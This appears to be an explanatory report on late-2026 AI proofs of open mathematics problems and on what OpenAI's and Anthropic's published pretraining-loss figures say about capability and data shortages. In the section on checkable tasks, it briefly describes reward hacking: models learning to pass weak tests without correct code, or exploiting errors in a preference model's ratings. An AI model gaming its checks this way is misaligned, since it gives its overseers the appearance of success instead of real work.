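Open problems in mathematics test for novelty better than school exercises do, because they have no existing solutions that could appear in a model's training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

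The model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9% of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most attempts used a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the release might contain more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades combined. He added that it brought the field no closer to settling its central question, P versus NP.

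That question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as they are.

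### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of constraints on pairs of unknowns. On the seven-hour clock used earlier for modular addition, a small system might be

$$a-b=1,\qquad b-c=1,\qquad c-a=1 \pmod 7$$

Adding the three equations gives 0 = 3, so at most two can hold. In a unique game, choosing a value for one unknown in a constraint fixes the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one unknown and working out the others from it.

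The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard once even a few constraints have to fail. With enough possible values, it would be NP-hard to tell a system in which 99% of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1% can, and the same would be true of percentages even closer to 100 and 0. By 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had proved this with about 50% in place of 99%, as Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains. If the full conjecture is true, a known method called semidefinite programming would give the best approximation that any fast algorithm can for a wide range of problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018).

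Proofs in this field often replace the value of each unknown with a long codeword, so that a checker can test a constraint by reading only a few entries. One standard choice is the long code. For an unknown with three possible values, it has an entry for every string of three bits. To encode the value 2, each entry copies the second bit of its string:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
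|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A noise test helps to tell whether a list of entries is a real codeword. The checker picks a random string, flips each bit with a 1% chance and compares the entries for the two strings. Each entry in a real codeword depends on only one bit of its string, so the two entries differ 1% of the time. If the entries in a false codeword follow the majority of a great many bits, they differ about 6% of the time, because a few flips can change a close majority. An unknown with 100 possible values needs a codeword of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and researchers later devised a "short code" to reduce this length.

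OpenAI's proof uses neither of these. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, read the paper the night it was released. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz as saying that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively by repeatedly applying the same procedure to its own output. Moshkovitz compared the code to the work of aliens.

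People had been encoding values and testing them with noise for decades, so the model worked within an existing framework, but the code itself was new. It is more than a rearrangement of known parts, since it made possible a proof that no one had found with the known codes. Still, it may be useful only for this proof, and Moshkovitz suspects that another proof exists with a more natural code.

### VP ≠ VNP

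On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives them as

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

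The determinant and the permanent of a matrix with 13 rows and columns are each a sum of more than six billion products. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid writing out every product. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications and keeps the number of steps below some fixed power of n, the number of rows.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's result. For some constant c, and with logarithms to base 2, the number of steps is at least

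$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but the exponent grows very slowly. If c were 1, the bound would pass n¹⁰ only when n had about 300 digits. The best known methods need around 2ⁿ steps, so a much stronger result may be possible.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes both proofs as a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of zeros and ones. For any such list, he built a sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new step in the proofs was therefore the compression. Neither proof uses geometric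 complexity theory, a large programme that mathematicians had developed for this kind of problem, so the models didn't succeed by finishing the best-known human plan.

### Combination, construction or theory

The 2026 results differ in how much they added to existing mathematics. One of the more modest is the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The main new step was an inequality, which an Anthropic model proved by pairing strings of bits in a particular way.

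| Result | Existing ideas | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem (May) | Several subfields of mathematics | A combination that disproved a conjecture |
| Aaronson–Ambainis (November) | Lovett, Zhang and Reimer's work | A new inequality |
| Unique Games (October) | Codes and noise tests | A new code |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Diagonalisation | A way of compressing calculations |

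The unit-distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. According to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted, OpenAI's model combined known ideas cleverly in its work on the problem but "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques". Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes mathematicians who credited the model with original and ingenious ideas. Both assessments can be true, since it takes ingenuity to see that ideas from distant subfields fit together.

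It is harder to judge whether any result amounts to a new theory. A theory has its own concepts, which settle many questions, and people recognise it partly by seeing others use it. The best candidate so far appeared in late November. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. That week's releases included a proof that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, which settled a question from 1969. Root.cz infers that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems. If mathematicians confirm this, the framework would be the kind of new principle or framework for which Shalyt and colleagues had found no AI example.

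Fortnow is more sceptical about P versus NP, the largest problem. On 4 November, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next but still believed that P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own. A proof of VP ≠ VNP came 19 days later, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, came the same month. In December Fortnow still told readers not to expect an answer on P versus NP soon. Aaronson wrote in November that nobody knew whether a proof would come the next day, the next month or in a year.

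The physicist Matt Strassler gives another reason for caution in an essay collected by Planet Musings (2026). Some of the famous results, including the one on fluid flow, are counterexamples, and finding a counterexample is easier than proving that none exists. This caution doesn't apply to the results on Unique Games and VP ≠ VNP, which are proofs of general statements.

The results show that a model trained on a fixed stock of text can produce constructions that were not in that text. They don't show that a model could do this without human text, because all these models were trained on a vast amount of human mathematics, and the results don't separate the effect of that text from the effect of reinforcement learning.

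### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

Judging whether a method is new requires knowing what the model had already seen. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Training of the model it used had begun only 11 days earlier, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Hours before OpenAI's publication, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted results obtained with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that these results built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

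Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on this unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this but acknowledges that it set the model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea was human and the model completed it. Otherwise, two teams reached similar results separately, which often happens in mathematics when the necessary ideas are already in circulation. Either way, this is not a good example of a concept with no human source. The Unique Games code is a better one because an expert in the field did not recognise it.

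### The limits of checkable tasks

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can easily check a formal proof, and the result doesn't depend on taste or on an experiment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable where they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made checkable. Even a checkable task can have a weak checker, so a model that writes software may learn to pass the tests without writing a correct program.

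The October papers show the same limit within mathematics. Many of their proofs, including the one for Unique Games, come with a version that a computer can check for correctness, but there is no precise test for clarity. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games paper had many irrelevant citations and was so badly written that it was impossible to read without an AI's help. Strassler found most of the papers long and extremely hard to read. Clarity matters for abstraction because a mathematical concept becomes useful to other people only when someone explains why it works.

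People also chose the questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with old ones. A checker can determine whether a model has proved a statement, but not whether the statement was worth proving. The same essay mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying and failing to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity. In physics the final check is an experiment, which can take years, so a model cannot make millions of attempts and learn from each result.

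Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. One would expect this gap if models improve fastest where they can make their own data. For open-ended tasks, developers usually train a second model on people's preferences and use its ratings as the reward. These ratings only approximate what people want, and a model can learn to exploit their errors. The ratings also depend on human judgements, so a shortage of human data could still hold back reinforcement learning in fields where no program can check the answer.

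## Pretraining loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of loss figures for their base models, which AI companies usually keep secret. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025, although its models became much more capable, and then fell steeply in 2026. The figures can show whether loss and capability move together, but neither company revealed how much text it had used, so they give only indirect evidence about a shortage of text.

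### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay gives the loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 released models and one unreleased model on a sample of OpenAI's own program code that the company keeps out of training. The approximate values below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the essay. The other values come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

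| Model | Released | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | None | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki argues that lower loss brings abilities nobody can predict from the loss value. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. When OpenAI began giving open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model started solving them. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

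Cotra, Denain and Cunningham work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the faster rate continues from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range in early 2027.

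Pachocki credits the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Automated research contributed less, though AI helped design the most recent models.

### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI's test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. A small sample could easily produce the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but it is a less likely explanation for a fall of 0.14, particularly because every model had to predict the same code.

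OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens raise it even if the model predicts the code equally well. If the new tokenizer put 5% more code into each token, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that isn't visible in the published figures. Mowshowitz reports concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so that can't explain why the loss stayed flat from then until late 2025.

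With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A second company has therefore reached a loss well below that of OpenAI's 2025 models, which makes it less likely that the low loss is an artefact.

The test's reliance on code is a more serious limitation. A developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without improving the model's predictions of text about history or medicine. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The figures are also weak evidence about rare concepts in ordinary text, where a shortage of data would probably matter most.

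Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code either. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would be almost half of the possible reduction if the minimum were 0.6, but less than a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the minimum, but expects each small reduction there to bring a larger improvement in ability.

### A single score for capability

Anthropic's reply compares loss with capability, which requires a single number for capability. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare models even if they haven't all taken the same tests. In a common form of the method,

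$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half of the questions right. A program chooses the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks for its own index, most of them private, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's index and 169.9 on Anthropic's.

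Equal gains on the index need not be equal gains in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index's points to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. An apparent acceleration on the index could therefore come partly from how the statisticians built the scale.

### Rising capability at a constant loss

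Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on capability limits based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses what reinforcement learning adds, because developers measure loss before that stage.

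OpenAI's models provide the clearest examples of differences in capability that pretraining loss does not predict. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's is almost identical at 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scores 137, 12 points below o3.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The table uses 机器之心's figures, with the release date of Fable 5.2 corrected to November.

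| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
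| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's 0.24 is not better than OpenAI's 0.76. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's is smoother. Its loss fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 and the spring of 2026, and the released models continued at roughly that rate. The rate doubles only if the unreleased November model is included.

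Loss and capability don't match closely in 2026 either. The unreleased August model predicted code better than Opus 5.5 but scored lower on the index. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.141 drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points more than o3, and that difference includes any gain from reinforcement learning.

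METR also found that neither of the two capability indices it examined sped up when OpenAI's loss fell steeply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers that might explain this mismatch. Models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they write out their reasoning. OpenAI may have improved this skill in some years and the base model in others, so a benchmark score that reflects both would rise steadily.

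Some differences in loss may also mean very little. Kaplan points out that a developer can raise a model's measured loss without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how quickly the weight updates shrink at the end of training.

These records show that capability can keep rising after loss stops falling. They are weaker evidence about whether models form new concepts, since reinforcement learning could raise benchmark scores by making a model use its old concepts more reliably. The mathematics results are better evidence of novelty, and OpenAI got them only after its base models had improved. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the breakthrough, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

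### How much text a Claude model needs

Anthropic also revealed that its models need less compute than outsiders had assumed. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of exactly that size would need

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\times 10^{26}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{13}$$

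or about 18 trillion tokens, for a model with 900 billion parameters. This is about half the size of the largest published training datasets and a sixth of the 110 trillion tokens of distinct usable text that Epoch AI's central estimates imply for the indexed web. With four passes over the same text, the developer would need fewer than 5 trillion distinct tokens.

Anthropic may use more text than the rule suggests. To use all 110 trillion tokens within 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to train a model with about 150 billion parameters on more than 700 tokens per parameter, 36 times the Chinchilla ratio. Meta exceeded that ratio with its smallest Llama 3 model. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which lets developers process more text with the same compute. But the compute figure is not evidence that Anthropic has run out of text.

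According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because better algorithms now contribute more than bigger runs. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource, but developers use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, the date when the largest training run needs all the text on the web could keep getting later, and capability could keep rising in the meantime.

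### Why OpenAI's loss stayed flat

While OpenAI's loss was flat, many observers thought progress was slowing. Sutskever gave his speech about the end of pretraining in December 2024. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5. *OpenAI just released GPT-5* (Lee, 2025) presented that model as a demonstration of both the power and the limits of pretraining. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called the launch of GPT-5 "uneventful".

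Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But GPT-5.2 scores 153 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. GPT-5 may have seemed like a small advance because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in other models. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 but only 3 points higher than o3, which had come out four months earlier.

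A shortage of text is one possible reason the loss stayed flat. GPT-4.5 is evidence against a strict limit, since OpenAI lowered the loss in the middle of the flat period by training a larger model. OpenAI then returned to base models with a higher loss, which suggests that loss was not the only thing that mattered.

A shortage of chips explains that choice better. A larger model costs more to train and run, and reinforcement learning and experiments need the same chips as pretraining. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to keep growing until 2026, when the first gigawatt data centres for a single AI company would be complete. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply that year. But the compute explanation is less convincing for Anthropic, which improved its models while keeping most training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP.

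OpenAI also had a way to improve its models that used less compute. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised their score from 127 points with GPT-4o to 149 with o3, without a better base model. The larger GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. With a limited number of chips, OpenAI had good reason to use them for reasoning first and return to pretraining later.

The fall in loss in 2026 supports the explanation that chips were scarce and easier gains were available elsewhere. If a lack of text had set a firm limit, the loss should have stayed flat unless OpenAI found a large new supply, and the biggest published datasets did not grow much that year. More text of the same kind is also unlikely to have produced such a large fall. By the original Chinchilla formula, an unlimited supply would lower the loss by about 0.09 for a model already trained on 10 trillion tokens,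 but OpenAI's loss fell by 0.14. However, the formula describes web text, and a large increase in the share of code could have had a bigger effect on this test.

A milder version of the data explanation is still possible, in which text was scarce until researchers found a way around the shortage. OpenAI hasn't said what its long-term research achieved, but it may have produced better synthetic data or methods for learning more from each token. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how much distinct human text it used for each point on its curve.

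### Has progress speeded up once or twice?

The public index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the best score has gone up by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

The acceleration doesn't appear on every test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. If so, the index may partly measure how well the benchmarks match what developers trained for.

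In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz summarises the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the change to AI helping with research and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether METR considered a shortage of data.

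The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both changes, and Anthropic may have adopted it later. If so, AI assistance would not be needed to explain Anthropic's speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a sudden jump with Anthropic's much larger Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one.

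The cause matters for forecasts because reinforcement learning might provide only a one-time boost. The commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that developers were quickly raising reinforcement learning compute to the level of pretraining compute, and that once it got there, progress would return to its earlier pace, less than a year ahead of the old trend. Later gains would depend more on better base models, so a shortage of text would matter more. If AI is instead speeding up research, it could also help developers find ways for models to learn more from existing text.

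### Adding a data limit to a forecast

A forecaster can account for a shortage of training text by giving extra compute less weight once the text runs out. Many forecasts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains an influential example from 2020, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute human-level AI would need and when developers would have it. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, also uses effective compute in its model, so a forecaster could add a data limit there in the same way.

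Suppose developers have just used all the text, and x is the factor by which they increase compute after that. With more text available, they would divide the increase between parameters and data. The corrected Chinchilla fit has nearly equal exponents for the two, so both can be rounded to a = 0.35. Half of the reducible loss then comes from the parameter term and half from the data term. When all new compute goes into parameters, only the first half shrinks, and the share of the reducible loss that remains is

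$$\frac{1 + x^{-a}}{2}$$

With unlimited text, the remaining share would be x^(−a/2). Setting the two equal gives the increase in ordinary compute that would have had the same effect:

$$x_{\text{equivalent}} = \left(\frac{1 + x^{-a}}{2}\right)^{-2/a}$$

If compute grows fivefold every year, the result is:

| Years after text runs out | Increase in compute | Equivalent increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 4 times |
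| 2 | 25 times | 11 times |
| 3 | 125 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 625 times | 30 times |
| No limit | Unlimited | 52 times |

The shortage has little effect in the first year and a large one by the fourth. Better algorithms can make up for much of it. Suppose that some level of capability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as developers have on the day the text runs out. The time to reach it depends on how much algorithms improve each year:

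| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years with unlimited text | Years with fixed text | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | Never | No end |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 3.4 | 10 months |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.0 | Under 3 months |

The second table assumes that better algorithms reduce the need for text as well as for compute. If they saved only compute, they would have the same effect as more chips, and the data limit would cap the equivalent increase at 52 times, well short of the thousandfold goal. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast data efficiency is improving, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published. The experiments with ensembles and rewritten text suggest that data efficiency can improve, but they used small models.

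The calculation also leaves out what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. A cruder estimate that includes it uses Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, a gain of 28 points takes two years. Suppose better base models account for 6 of those 14 points, which is how much models without reasoning gain each year, and a lack of text eliminates all 6. At the remaining 8 points a year, the same gain would take three and a half years. This estimate probably overstates the direct effect of the lack of text, because base models can improve without more of it. But it also leaves out the possibility that reinforcement learning works less well on a base model that has stopped improving.

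Uncertainty about what benchmark scores mean may matter as much as any delay from a shortage of training data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. Naam cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts implied. A forecaster who accepts this would expect practical effects to come later, whether or not training text runs out.
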